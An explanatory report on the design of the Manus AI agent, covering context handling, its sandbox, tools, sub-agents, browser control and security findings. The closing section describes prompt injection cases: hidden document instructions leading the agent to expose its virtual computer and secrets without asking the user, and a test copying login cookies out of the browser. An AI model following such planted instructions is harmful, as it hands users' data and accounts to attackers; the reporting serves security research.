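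More capable agents seem to benefit more from a shortened history. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points on a data analysis test, while one group of weaker agents fell into long, repetitive runs 23% of the time instead of 11%. Runs also needed 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls, and the rewritten contexts no longer matched the cache. Manus used leading commercial models, so it was more likely to benefit. It also left the context alone until it neared the threshold, which would have limited the extra calls and cache misses.

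### From the to-do list to a planner

Early users often noticed that Manus wrote a file called todo.md, a list of steps that it ticked off as it worked. In July Ji explained that the list helped keep the model's attention on the task. Models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long context, and after dozens of tool calls the user's request is far from the end. Each time the agent rewrote the list, it put the remaining goals back at the end of the context, where the model was more likely to take them into account.

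Three months later, Ji was much less fond of the list. In Zhang's transcript, he says that perhaps one action in three in some task logs from March or April had gone on updating it. Each update took a full turn of the loop, in which the model read the entire context to tick off an item. Schmid's *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), a 4 December summary of the webinar, gives the waste as about 30% of tokens, but Ji was counting actions.

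By October the current version of Manus no longer used todo.md. Instead, a separate planner managed the plan, and the main agent called it like any other tool. Ji thought a second agent was useful because it could review the work from an outside perspective and run on a different model. He conceded that the old list still produced good results, but he objected to the expense.

The planner solves the attention problem only if the plan reaches the main model at the right time. Schmid writes that the scaffolding inserted the plan into the context only when the model needed it, but neither he nor Ji explains how the scaffolding determined when that was. Ji also gave no figures for how often the agent strayed from its task with the list or with the planner. So although the change is good evidence that Manus became cheaper to run, it is weaker evidence that the agent got better at keeping track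 of its task.

### Errors and repetition

If each step succeeds with probability r and the agent never repairs a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ, the formula that Mittal tested. If each step is 99% reliable, a 50-step task would succeed only about 60% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

Ji recommended leaving failed attempts in the context, together with any error messages, rather than deleting them before the model tries again, as developers are often tempted to do. He argued that a model becomes less likely to repeat an action when its context shows that the action failed, and he called the practice one of the most effective ways to improve an agent's behaviour.

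Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They then restored the same situation several times with different versions of the history and had another model finish the job. When a note pointed out the error and gave the right value, the model got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% when the note contained nothing useful. When the researchers rewrote the history to look as if the agent had saved the right value, but left the wrong one in place, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. The helpful note, however, contained the correct answer, which Manus's scaffolding would not normally have had.

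Ji's claim that a visible failure discourages repetition is less well supported. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. When the models had four possible actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards. The models were copying the call from their context, even though an error message followed it. Deleting the attempt made matters worse, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the effect. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2025, and the tendency to copy weakened as the models grew. Gumaan's results support Ji's advice to keep a record of failures but raise doubts about keeping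 the exact wording.

There is also some evidence that agents learn from their own recoveries. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. Some of that gap may be because certain types of error are always easy to fix.

The tendency to copy causes trouble even when nothing has failed. Ji wrote that when Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the context was full of them. It could then overgeneralise or make things up, so an applicant might get an assessment that fitted the previous candidate better. To counter this, the engineers slightly varied the wording, layout or order of information in the context.

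This variation seems to conflict with the rule that data should always appear in a fixed order. The scaffolding can do both if it varies each new entry when adding it and never changes it afterwards, because the cache only requires old text to stay the same. Ji did not say how Manus combined the two, or how much the variation helped. For large batches, users also had Wide Research, which kept each sub-agent's context short.

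### Knowledge that the user approved

Manus had a feature called knowledge that carried a user's preferences from one session into later ones. Ji's example in Zhang's transcript is a user who always wants results in Excel. A small separate agent reviewed the conversation and picked out what was worth keeping. Manus then showed the proposed memories to the user, who accepted or rejected them.

Asking for approval let users catch a wrong conclusion before it affected later work, but it also meant that each user had to teach Manus the same things. For example, charts with Chinese, Japanese or Korean text often came out with faulty characters, and many users separately told the agent to switch to a particular font. Ji said the company was exploring ways to learn from such corrections collectively without retraining a model. His account doesn't show that subscribers had this feature in December.

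### Rebuilding by removal

By its own count, the team had rebuilt the framework four times by July and five by October. Ji expected to keep rebuilding it, because new models perform better than old ones and also behave differently. Every month or two, the engineers kept the framework fixed and replaced a weaker model with a stronger one. If performance rose sharply, they took it as a sign that the framework would benefit from future models too. If it barely changed, the framework was probably limiting the model.

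Ji ended his presentation by warning developers against too much context engineering. He said that the biggest improvements since the launch had come from removing parts of the system and relying more on the model, and that each simplification had made Manus faster, more stable and smarter. The to-do list is his clearest example. The team also tried making the agent write a program for every action, but returned to a mixture of programs and ordinary tool calls because programs offer fewer safeguards against badly formed output.

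The to-do list shows how a simpler design can save money, but the claim that simplification made Manus smarter is harder to assess because the models were improving over the same months. Any gains could have come from the new models or the simpler framework. The company asked users to rate each completed session from one to five stars, ran automated tests with known answers, and employed interns to judge websites and charts. It could have used these methods to separate the two effects, but it published no comparison from any of them.

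Two listeners' accounts of a long interview Ji gave in December suggest that his approach had changed little by the time of the sale. *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026) lists compression and moving material into files among his main technical themes, along with caution about MCP, which can fill the context with descriptions of outside tools. *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands* adds that he treated recovery from errors as a central aim. Both accounts are paraphrases, and neither gives thresholds or describes the planner. The product Meta bought therefore probably kept recent work in the context and older work in files, but it is less certain that it used the 128,000-token trigger or the same layout for the summary form.

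## The virtual computer, its tools and the sub-agents: accounts from Manus and a supplier

The files that served as the agent's memory were in the sandbox, a complete Linux machine that Manus created for each task. The sandbox had a browser and a shell, the program that runs typed commands. It also held the user's attachments, the files the agent made, and the settings and access keys the task needed. This description comes from a Manus article dated 14 January 2026, two weeks after the sale, but the arrangement was older. Manus' *Introducing Wide Research*, from July 2025, already mentions a dedicated virtual machine behind every session. In the workshop *Building Intelligent Research Agents with Manus*, Leo (2025), one of the company's engineers, also told developers that every chat had its own sandbox.

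A full computer let the agent handle jobs that the company had not planned for. Co-founder Tao Zhang gave the example of a user who uploads a compressed archive of several hundred PDFs. The agent unpacks the archive, extracts the relevant figures from each document and puts them in a spreadsheet. According to ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, he contrasted Manus with Cursor, an AI code editor that runs on the user's own machine. Cursor had to ask permission before each action because a mistake could damage the user's computer. Manus could work without those interruptions, and the user could close the laptop and wait for a notification.

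The agent had administrator rights on its machine, so it could change system files or even format the disk. If it damaged the machine beyond repair, Manus supplied another. The agent's software ran elsewhere. In March 2025 Ji explained that the code in the sandbox only received commands from the agents, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). Wiping the disk would therefore destroy working files but not the user's account or conversation.

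In the spring, the virtual computer ran Ubuntu 22.04, a common version of Linux. When heise online's testers mentioned a newer version in their request, the agent checked the machine and corrected them. The agent's answer is more trustworthy than its description of its own design, because a single command can reveal the version. It also matches the files that the GitHub user jlia0 posted in March. By October, Ji was describing a customised Linux system. Notes on his December interview, in *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?*, also mention Windows, but E2B and Tao Zhang had earlier described Windows only as a plan. It is unclear whether subscribers could use a Windows machine by the time of the sale.

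### Firecracker and long sessions

E2B's software created the machines with Firecracker, an Amazon Web Services system for running small virtual machines. Manus had first tried Docker, which runs programs in containers that share the core of the server's operating system, whereas each virtual machine runs its own. According to E2B, Docker took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked functions that the agent needed to install software. A new E2B machine started in about 150 milliseconds, and the Manus team had the service working within half a day.

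The comparison overstates the advantage of E2B's product. Docker containers often start within a second or two, so the delay was probably at least partly due to how Manus had set them up. Even 15 seconds would have been only about 6% of a four-minute task. The need for a complete operating system is a stronger reason for the choice. Manus also ran E2B's software on its own servers, so E2B may have known less about later changes than a supplier hosting the machines would have. However, the notes on Ji's December interview mention Firecracker, which suggests that Manus was still using it.

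The machines could run for hours, and Manus could pause one and resume it later without losing the agent's files. This let the agent wait when it needed the user to answer a question, provide a website password or help with a test that blocks automated visitors.

An inactive sandbox went to sleep and woke when the user returned to the task. Under the rules in the January article, Manus could delete it after seven days of continuous sleep for free users and 21 days for Pro subscribers. E2B's undated case study gives a limit of 14 days for paid users. That may reflect an earlier policy, so the exact limit in December is uncertain.

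If a user reopened a task after Manus had deleted its machine, the company created a new one and restored the uploaded attachments, finished products, slides and website projects, but not temporary files or intermediate code. A user who returned to a report after a month would still have the report but might have lost the script that calculated its figures. This also weakens Ji's claim that compaction loses nothing, because some file paths kept in the context might point to missing files.

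Someone who opened a shared link to a session saw only the conversation and the finished files, but a collaborator invited into the session could ask the agent to open or change anything in the sandbox. Manus disabled connectors in collaborative sessions and advised users to start a new task if the old sandbox contained private files.

### Three layers of action

In October 2025 Ji described three ways, which he called layers, for the agent to act on its computer. The top layer was a set of 10 or 20 functions, or tool calls, whose descriptions stayed in the context throughout a task. They covered basic operations such as reading and writing files, running shell commands, searching the web and controlling the browser.

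The middle layer was a set of command-line utilities the company had installed on the machine, including file converters and speech recognition. The standing instructions gave the utilities' folder and the names of the most common ones, but did not explain how to use them. The agent could run any utility with the option "--help" to print its usage instructions. This worked the same way for every utility because Manus's developers had written them all. The utilities suited jobs with long output. If a user uploaded a two-hour recording, for instance, the agent could save the transcript to a file and search it for "budget", so that only the matching lines entered the context.

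At the bottom were software packages and data services, which the agent used by writing Python scripts. Leo gave the example of looking for a pickleball court in Singapore, where courts are hard to book. The agent wrote a script that ran six browsers at once to check a government booking site, and it found a court where he could play in two weeks. He did not say that the agent booked it.

All three layers used the same small set of functions. The model called the shell function to run a utility. To use a data service, it saved a script with the file function and ran it with the shell function. The company could therefore add utilities and services without changing the tool descriptions at the front of the context, which preserved the KV cache.

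### How Manus reached MCP tools

MCP made this arrangement more important. Each service a user connects may add a dozen or more tools, each with its own description, and Ji said MCP had turned a small, fixed set of actions into one that could grow without limit. Manus left those tools out of the model's list of functions and installed a utility that could call them from the command line.

Manus' *What are MCP Connectors?* gives the example of a user who links to an event plan in Notion and asks the agent to write a description of each event and add it to Google Calendar. The page doesn't show the commands, but judging from Ji's account, the agent would use the MCP utility to find and run the Notion tool that reads a document. It would write the descriptions, use the same utility to create the calendar entries, and then update the Notion plan to show that the events had been scheduled.

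This saves space in the context, but looking up a tool's instructions can take an extra turn or two. The model may also overlook a useful tool because it hasn't read the description. Ji did not say how often either happened. The trade-off was probably worthwhile for users with many connected services, since most of their tools would be irrelevant to any one task.

### Data services that Manus paid for

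Manus bought access to private databases and live financial data on its users' behalf and put the keys in the sandbox. Tao Zhang explained that ordinary consumers are unlikely to know how to call a data service from a program. Ji said the subscription covered the cost. Users did not need a separate account with the supplier, but under the company's credit rules, outside data services used credits.

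Under the rules in the files from March, the agent had to prefer these services to web searches, and web searches to the model's own knowledge. It could call only services whose documentation had appeared in the context, because a model may otherwise invent a plausible name for a service that doesn't exist.

The full list of suppliers is unknown. Based on users' descriptions, Sacra's *Manus combined browser research and integrations* suggests that a company called Parallel provided the research system. The evidence for this is weak, because neither Ji nor Tao Zhang mentioned Parallel in the talks described here.

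### A year of share prices

Ji used share prices to explain why a script is sometimes better than a direct tool call. Suppose a user asks how a company's shares performed over the past year. A year has about 250 trading days, so if each day's row of date, prices and trading volume takes 40 tokens, the table would add about 10,000 tokens to the context. Tables for 20 companies would add 200,000, which is around the length at which Ji said most models deteriorate.

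With a script, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the documentation for the financial data service.
2. It writes a script that requests the year's prices, saves them to a file and calculates the overall gain, the highest and lowest closing prices and the largest fall.
3. It runs the script in the shell.
4. The script prints the four results, perhaps 50 tokens in all, and the scaffolding adds them to the context.

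If the user then asks for a chart, another script can read the saved prices. The model never has to copy the figures or do the arithmetic itself, which removes two common sources of error. The March instructions required the agent to save retrieved data to files and never to calculate "mentally".

A script can also combine several requests. In another of Ji's examples, a script gets a list of cities, finds each city's code and uses the codes to look up the weather. With separate tool calls, the model would have to read each result before making the next request.

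The disadvantage is that the model receives less of the evidence. If a company had split each share in two and the script didn't adjust for this, the price would appear to have halved overnight. A model given only the final percentage could report a large loss that never happened unless it checked the daily prices, while one with the whole table in its context might detect the sudden drop.

### Why the agent did not write code for everything

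Manus tried the simpler design that these advantages suggest, in which the agent writes a program for every action. Researchers call this approach CodeAct. Manus gave it up, mainly because of badly formed code.

An ordinary tool call is easier to control than a Python program. In the March files, the function for choosing from a drop-down menu has two fields, and both must contain whole numbers. Constrained decoding can enforce this format, though it can't tell whether the model has chosen the right menu option. A Python program can take so many valid forms that Ji considered the same method very hard to apply. One missing bracket can stop the whole program, and the agent then has to use another turn to repair it.

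Ji said that utilities were poorly suited to quick exchanges with the interface because Manus had to show users each interaction. This was another reason to keep direct functions for basic actions. His rule was to use code for anything that a program could work out by itself, and functions or utilities for the rest. The reasoning is sound, but he gave no failure rates for the abandoned design or for the mixture that replaced it.

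### Why sources give different numbers of tools

Published accounts give Manus 29 tools, 27 tools or between 10 and 20. The highest figure comes from the files that jlia0 posted in March 2025, which list 29 functions:

| Type | Number | What the functions did |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 12 | Open pages, click, type, scroll and run JavaScript |
| Files | 5 | Read, write, edit and search files |
| Shell | 5 | Run commands, check on them and stop them |
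| Messages | 2 | Inform the user or ask a question |
| Publishing | 2 | Give temporary access to a site or publish it permanently |
| Other | 3 | Search the web, make a Manus page and end the task |

Tao Zhang gave the figure of 27 in both E2B's case study and the talk that ZenML summarised. He may have left out the two message functions, since they don't operate the computer, but neither source lists the tools. The set may also have changed. *Manus Functions*, another copied list, includes a function, missing from the March files, for saving images from a web page. E2B mentions saving images too. Sacra also uses the number 29, but for outside integrations and tools together, which looks like a muddled version of the March count.

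By October Ji put the number of functions at 10 or 20, and Schmid, summarising the webinar in December, wrote "~20". The best estimate for the product Meta bought is therefore 10 to 20. Ji's rule of thumb for developers was to stay below 30, though he admitted the number was arbitrary. The agent was no less capable than in March, because it could run a utility or write a script to do jobs that no longer had their own function.

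### One main agent and a few helpers

E2B called Manus a multi-agent system, in which a planner divided the request into subtasks and executor agents carried them out. But Tao Zhang said the company behind Manus rejected systems made of specialised agents. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Manus had several agents but one general agent did nearly all the work.

Ji listed four agents in October. The executor talked to the user and used the computer, a planner managed the plan, and a knowledge agent reviewed conversations for preferences worth saving. The fourth, which he qualified with a "maybe", registered data services. He didn't explain its job, but the March files contain a module that put documentation for relevant services into the executor's context, so the later agent may have done something similar.

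The same division existed at the launch. According to The Decoder, Ji said then that users dealt only with the executor, which couldn't see the inner workings of the planner or the knowledge agent. This kept the executor's context shorter. It also meant that a user who tricked it into describing the whole system would probably get an invented answer.

The early planner may also have helped the main agent choose tools. ZenML reports that, before each tool call, a separate planner agent reasoned about which tool to use and with what settings, and the scaffolding inserted the planner's reasoning into the main agent's context. Tao Zhang called this "thought injection". Anthropic later built similar reasoning into its Claude models, so Manus may no longer have needed the extra step by December.

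Many other systems assign agents to roles such as designer, programmer and manager. Ji argued that companies divide work this way because one person can hold only so much in mind, and that an AI system need not do the same. Each additional agent also has to learn what the others have done. The company therefore added agents cautiously and usually let the executor call them like tools. For example, the executor could run a complex search by calling a function named something like "advanced search". The function started a sub-agent that ran several queries, discarded most of what it found and returned the rest in a fixed format.

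### Two ways to brief a sub-agent

The executor had to decide how much information to pass to each sub-agent it started. For a task with a short, clear instruction, it sent only the instruction. Ji's example was searching a large body of code for one passage. The executor needs only the passage's location, and the failed searches would just fill its context.

Ji recommended giving a sub-agent the whole history when its task depends on everything that came before. For example, a sub-agent that writes the final report on a long research project may need the earlier searches, the notes and the reasons for rejecting certain sources. The executor could instead save everything to files for the sub-agent to read, but this would take longer and might use even more tokens.

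Sharing the history is expensive because a sub-agent's context starts with its own instructions and tools, so the sub-agent can't use the cache. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Ji quoted, a history of 100,000 tokens would cost 30 cents to process without the cache and 3 cents with it. Thirty cents is a small amount for one final report, but sharing the history would add $15 to a job with 50 sub-agents, so short instructions make much more sense at that scale.

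### How Wide Research divided a task

Wide Research was Manus's system for such jobs. It launched on 31 July 2025 for subscribers on the most expensive plan, and by 29 October it was open to all subscribers. Ji said the company called it "agentic map reduce" internally. MapReduce is an established method for processing large amounts of data, in which many computers work on separate pieces and the system then combines their results.

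Suppose a user wants to compare 50 companies. The main agent breaks the request into 50 tasks and decides what each answer must contain, perhaps the company's name, headquarters, latest annual revenue and a source for the revenue. It then starts a sub-agent with an empty context for each company. Each sub-agent can search, browse and run code like an ordinary Manus session. When it finishes, it calls a function named "submit result", and constrained decoding forces the answer into the form that the main agent chose. The main agent can then combine the 50 answers as rows in a spreadsheet.

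Ji thought it was harder to get consistent answers from sub-agents than to give them instructions, and the form solves part of that problem. Without it, one sub-agent might return a paragraph and another a list. But the form can't ensure that the contents are comparable. One sub-agent could enter revenue for the calendar year and another for a financial year ending in March, and both answers would fit the form.

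The sub-agents did not communicate with one another, so an invented fact about one company couldn't influence the research on the next, as it might if a single agent handled the whole list. But this also kept a sub-agent from noticing that another had used a different definition. Only the main agent saw all the answers, and it had not done the research behind them.

Manus's accounts differ on whether sub-agents shared the main agent's computer. In Zhang's transcript, Ji says that the main agent can pass material to sub-agents by sharing the same sandbox, so that it only has to send a file path. Manus's 29 October post *Wide Research* describes every sub-agent as having "a complete virtual machine environment". Ji called sharing "one way" to pass information, so Manus may have used both arrangements. The sub-agents might also have had separate machines with access to common files. Ji was explaining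 the mechanism to developers, while the post was promoting the feature, but his answer was too brief to show which arrangement Manus used.

### Limits and missing tests

The company advised against using Wide Research for fewer than ten items or for tasks in which each step depends on the last. Users could not switch it on themselves; the agent started it when it judged that a task could be divided into parallel parts. According to *What is Wide Research?*, Manus' help page for version 1.6, Wide Research could run 20 subtasks at once and charged no more than 50 credits for each. With the Max agent, all the sub-agents used what the company called a more advanced model architecture.

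The marketing gives larger numbers. In July Ji demonstrated 100 sub-agents comparing 100 sneakers, and VentureBeat reported that they ran at the same time. According to the October post, 500 items would get 500 sub-agents. Manus' *What is Wide Research?*, a documentation page with the same title as the help page, says the company had tested the feature with up to 250 items. A limit of 20 at once would still allow a job of 250 items if the rest waited their turn. But 50 items would need about three rounds, which undermines the October post's claim that 50 items take about as long as five.

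Under the cap on credits, the subtasks for the 50 companies could use up to 2,500 credits, and those for 250 items up to 12,500. At 100 to 200 credits to the dollar, each item would cost at most 25 to 50 cents. The cap may also have limited the depth of the research, because a sub-agent that reached it would presumably have had to stop.

Manus said that Wide Research used fewer credits than a single agent would need for the same job. This is plausible because shorter contexts cost less to reread at each call. For example, if fifty sub-agents each researched one company in ten tool calls, starting with 10,000 tokens of context and adding 2,000 per call, they would process 9.5 million input tokens in total. One agent making all 500 calls would process about 50 million, even if compaction held its average context to 100,000 tokens. The real saving would be smaller, since the main agent must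 also combine the results and a single agent would read most of its input from the cache.

The evidence on quality is much weaker. In the October post, Manus claimed that ordinary AI systems begin to fabricate by the eighth or ninth item on a list, whereas Wide Research treats the 50th item as thoroughly as the first. The documentation describes a slower decline, with shorter answers from the tenth item and more errors from the 30th, but also states that fabrication begins at eight to ten items. It attributes this to "research" without naming a study. Ji's experience of the agent repeating itself on batches of résumés makes some decline believable, but doesn't establish where it starts or how much of it Wide Research prevented.

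VentureBeat noted at the launch that Manus had published no benchmark or comparison with a single agent. The later posts did not include one either, and no independent test of the feature seems to have appeared before the sale. Manus published recordings of finished jobs, including profiles of 250 AI researchers and edits to 50 profile photographs. The recordings show that the system could return a large, orderly result, but Manus chose which jobs to publish, and a complete table can still contain wrong answers.

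## How Manus acted in browsers: product documents and security research

Manus did much of its work in a web browser. By December 2025 it could use either the cloud browser in its sandbox, which was the default, or the user's own Chrome or Edge browser, which it controlled through an extension called Browser Operator. The browser it used determined which accounts it could reach and how much harm a hostile page could do.

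### How the agent read a page

To act in a browser, a language model needs a way to specify which button or search box to use. The files that jlia0 posted in March 2025, nine months before the sale, contain the fullest description of how Manus did this.

According to those files, the scaffolding gave the model a numbered list of the things on the page that it could click or type in, with the type and label of each. On a company database, item 3 might be a text box labelled "Search companies" and item 4 a button labelled "Log in". To press the button, the model only had to give the number 4. The list covered only the part of the page visible on a screen, and it sometimes missed things. When it did, the model could give the coordinates of a spot on the page instead.

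The scaffolding also tried to extract the page's text as Markdown. This version included text from further down the page, but it left out links and images and was not always complete. If it was not enough for the task, the agent had to scroll through the whole page. For example, if a company's profile named its investors near the bottom, the agent could read the names straight away, but to open an investor's own profile it would have to scroll until the link appeared in the numbered list.

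The model probably received screenshots too, since it is hard to choose coordinates without a picture of the page, although the browser rules in the March files don't mention them. The evidence from November is firmer. *Manus Rubra* (2025), an analysis of Browser Operator by the security company Mindgard, found that the extension converted a page's main text to Markdown and sent it out along with screenshots. Manus was evidently still using Markdown, at least in the extension. The extension picked out the text with Readability, an open-source program designed to find the main article on a page. Readability suits a news story better than a database page full of tables and charts, where the screenshots may have mattered more.

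### What the agent could do on a page

The 12 browser functions in the March files let the agent open pages, click, type, scroll, press keys, move the mouse, choose from a menu, run JavaScript, restart the browser and read its console. The console, where errors appear, was useful when the agent tested a website it had built.

The agent could make only one tool call per turn. The typing function could also press Enter after entering text, so a simple search took one call, but filling in a form with 20 boxes took at least 20 calls.

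The March instructions also required the agent to browse to the original pages instead of treating search-result snippets as sources. It had to compare several pages when checking a fact.

The user who obtained Manus's sandbox code found that it included Browser Use, an open-source program that lets language models operate a browser, The Decoder reported on 10 March. Ji confirmed the basic architecture and said that the agent would not exist without open source. Later that month, a SiliconANGLE (2025) story about Browser Use's funding also named Manus's maker as a user of the program. Browser Use gives a model a text version of each page, according to *Browser Use*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents. This fits the design described in the March files.

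It is unclear whether Manus still relied on Browser Use in December. The company had cut back the agent's functions by October, so it had probably merged or removed some of the original 12. Opening, clicking, typing and scrolling must have remained in some form, because the product could not have worked without them.

### Logging in to the cloud browser

The cloud browser needed no installation, worked from any device and kept malicious downloads off the user's computer. But it was not already logged in to the user's accounts, so the user had to log in during the session to use any website that required it, according to a comparison in Manus's documentation.

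The takeover feature was mainly for logging in to websites. When the agent reached a login page, it could pause and suggest that the user take control of the browser. The user typed the password into the website rather than the chat, then let the agent continue. Under the March instructions, the agent was to suggest a takeover for sensitive operations and actions with side effects, but only "when necessary", which left the decision to the model.

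A new sandbox for each session would have required users to log in again each time. In the October webinar, Ji said that users could choose to have Manus keep them logged in to a website. According to *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a 2026 profile of the agent by the security firm Adversa AI, a company document describes the cloud browser's sessions as encrypted. Encryption makes a stored login harder to steal, but it does not limit what the agent can do once logged in to the account.

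The correct password was not always enough to log in. Many websites treat a login from an unfamiliar computer as suspicious, especially one whose internet address belongs to a data centre. They may send a code to the user's phone or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors. The user then had to return to the task and complete the check.

### Browser Operator, step by step

Manus introduced Browser Operator on 18 November 2025 to avoid these interruptions. It began as a test version for the Pro, Plus and Team plans, and Manus opened it to all users on 22 November. A task went as follows:

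1. The user switched on "My Browser" in the list of connectors and installed the extension.
2. The user gave the agent a task that required the web. Manus asked for permission to control the browser, and the user clicked "Authorize".
3. The extension opened a new tab, in a tab group named after the task, and the agent worked there.
4. The user could watch, take over by clicking into the tab, or stop the agent by closing it.

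The browser ran on the user's computer, while the model and the scaffolding stayed in the cloud. The extension kept a connection open to Manus's server. According to Mindgard, the server sent commands to open a page, click or enter text, and the extension carried them out through Chrome's debugging interface, a powerful set of controls for software developers. Chrome displayed a small notice that a tab was being debugged, but Mindgard thought few users would connect it with an AI agent reading the page.

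This let users start a task from a phone and run it in the browser on their computer. The computer had to stay on and connected, whereas the cloud browser kept working after the user closed the laptop.

It got past login barriers by using the cookies already stored in the user's own browser. A login cookie is a small file that a website stores in the browser after the user logs in. The browser sends it back with each request, and the website accepts it in place of the password. The agent's requests also came from the user's home or office internet address, which the user had probably used to visit the website before, so its clicks looked like the user's.

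Manus exaggerated how smoothly Browser Operator would work. It promised no CAPTCHAs and no expired sessions in its launch post. But in a product document from the test period, it told users to check that their logins had not expired and warned that they might have to step in on websites with aggressive anti-bot measures. Browser Operator probably reduced interruptions, but Manus published no figures on how much.

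Manus also said that drag-and-drop and multi-step forms "may not work perfectly". Dragging may have been unreliable because none of the 12 functions in the March files held down the mouse button while moving the pointer, but the extension used different controls and may have failed for another reason. Multi-step forms are difficult because a wrong answer on one page can change or block the pages after it. Manus's documentation still listed both limitations in November 2026, almost a year after the sale.

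### One task in both browsers

The company suggested, for example, that users have Manus compare 20 competitors using data from their paid subscriptions to Crunchbase and PitchBook, two databases of companies and their investors.

In the cloud browser, the agent opens Crunchbase, reaches the login page and asks the user to take over. The user types the password, may also enter a code from a text message, and hands back control. For each of the 20 companies, the agent searches for the name, opens the profile and saves the funding figures to a file. It then opens PitchBook, where the user has to log in again. If the user leaves after sending the request, the agent might still be waiting at the first login page when they return.

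With Browser Operator, the user first checks that both accounts are logged in. Manus recommended a request such as "Use my Crunchbase account to research these companies", because "research these companies" alone doesn't tell the agent to use the subscription. After the user authorises the session, a new tab opens and the agent can start on the first company. It runs the same searches and produces the same kind of table, without stopping at either login page.

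The rest of the work takes just as long. If the agent needs three tool calls for each company on each website (to search for the name, open the profile and save the figures), the job takes 120 calls, more than twice as many as a typical task. The scaffolding would probably have to shorten the context during the job. Manus suggested combining Browser Operator with Wide Research for large batches, but it did not explain how several sub-agents would share one person's browser.

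### How rivals designed their browsers

OpenAI and Anthropic were selling browser agents in late 2025 too, and each had settled on one of the two approaches that Manus combined.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. Like Manus by default, it used a remote browser on a virtual computer, and the user could take control and hand it back, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Some steps, such as paying for items in a shopping cart, needed the user's input. The user had to supervise sensitive tasks in a "watch mode".

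ChatGPT agent also attached a cryptographic signature to each request it sent to a website, so the website could recognise the agent and decide whether to admit it. Browser Operator's advantage, by contrast, came from looking like the user. That helped subscribers reach the services they paid for, but it left those services with no easy way to apply different rules to an AI agent. Mindgard argued that websites should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

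Anthropic's Claude in Chrome was closer to Browser Operator. The extension read pages, clicked and moved between websites in the user's browser, and since September it had been able to work across several tabs in a group. Anthropic released it much more slowly than Manus released Browser Operator, which went from launch to all users, including those on the free plan, in four days. According to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan on 26 August, then expanded access to 10,000 on 16 September and to all paying customers on 18 December.

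Anthropic also offered finer control. From 24 November, a user could approve Claude's plan and let it work within that plan without further questions. From 18 December, a company's administrators could list the websites Claude was allowed or forbidden to use. A user who authorised Manus let it control the browser, and Mindgard found no way to restrict it to particular websites or actions.

| Product | Location of the browser | Who could use it by late December 2025 | How the user kept control |
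|---|---|---|---|
| Manus cloud browser | Manus's sandbox | All users | Takeover for logins and sensitive steps |
| Manus Browser Operator | The user's Chrome or Edge | All users | One authorisation per session, then watching the tab |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's virtual computer | Paying customers | Input at certain steps, supervision of sensitive tasks |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome | Paying customers | Permission requests or approval of a plan |

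### Why a web page can be dangerous

A model receives its developers' instructions, the user's request and the text of web pages in the same context, and it has no fully reliable way to separate instructions it should follow from text it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes instructions to AI agents into a web page, email or document. An agent that opens it may follow them, even if the user only asked for a summary.

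How much an attacker gains depends on what the agent can reach. In the cloud browser, that includes the files and access keys in the sandbox and any services the user has connected or logged in to. In the user's own browser, it may include email, banking and company systems unrelated to the task.

The earliest detailed finding about Manus concerned the sandbox. *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, published by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red in August 2025, showed that hidden instructions in a document could lead the agent to give an outsider control of its virtual computer, including any documents and secrets stored there. The agent took the steps that allowed this without asking the user to confirm them. Rehberger had reported the problem on 1 June through the company's ordinary support address, the only channel he could find.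 After two months of correspondence, he still could not tell what the company intended to fix, or when.

Mindgard published its analysis of Browser Operator within about two weeks of the launch. The extension asked for permission to read and change data on all websites, read cookies and use Chrome's debugging interface. In one test, Mindgard's researchers used it to copy cookies from an unrelated website and send them out of the browser. Anyone who has a login cookie may be able to use the account without the password.

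Manus told users that the extension did not need or see their passwords, which is consistent with what Mindgard found. But the company had also said that it did not store or transmit credentials, and a login cookie can serve as one. Mindgard's test showed that the extension could send cookies elsewhere, but not that Manus had ever collected them from customers.

Other assurances depended on Manus's own software working as intended. *Manus Browser Operator* (2025), the extension's Chrome Web Store listing, stated that the agent worked only in the tab the user assigned to it. The extension's permissions covered every website, so Chrome would not have enforced that limit. Manus said that users authorised the agent for each task, while Mindgard found that authorisation lasted for the whole conversation. Both can be true, but a user who approved a harmless search in the morning might not expect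 that approval to cover a follow-up request in the same conversation that afternoon.

Mindgard compared the extension to malware, which is harsher than its evidence supports. Its researchers said they took only a quick look, and the risk score of 100 out of 100 came from an automated tool that rates extensions largely by the permissions they request. Any extension that operates a browser in this way needs broad permissions, and Mindgard acknowledged that the design was not unique to Manus. Its complaint that users could not narrow those permissions for a particular job is more persuasive. Someone who wanted help only with Gmail could have used the Gmail connector instead, or put the extension in a separate Chrome profile logged in only to Gmail.

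Mindgard examined version 0.0.37 and mentioned neither a fix nor a reply from the company. Version 0.0.39 came out on 1 December and was still in the store in March 2026, so it was almost certainly the version in use at the time of the sale. It is not known whether the two updates in between changed anything Mindgard had criticised. The store listed 80,000 users in March, twice as many as Mindgard had counted a week after the launch.

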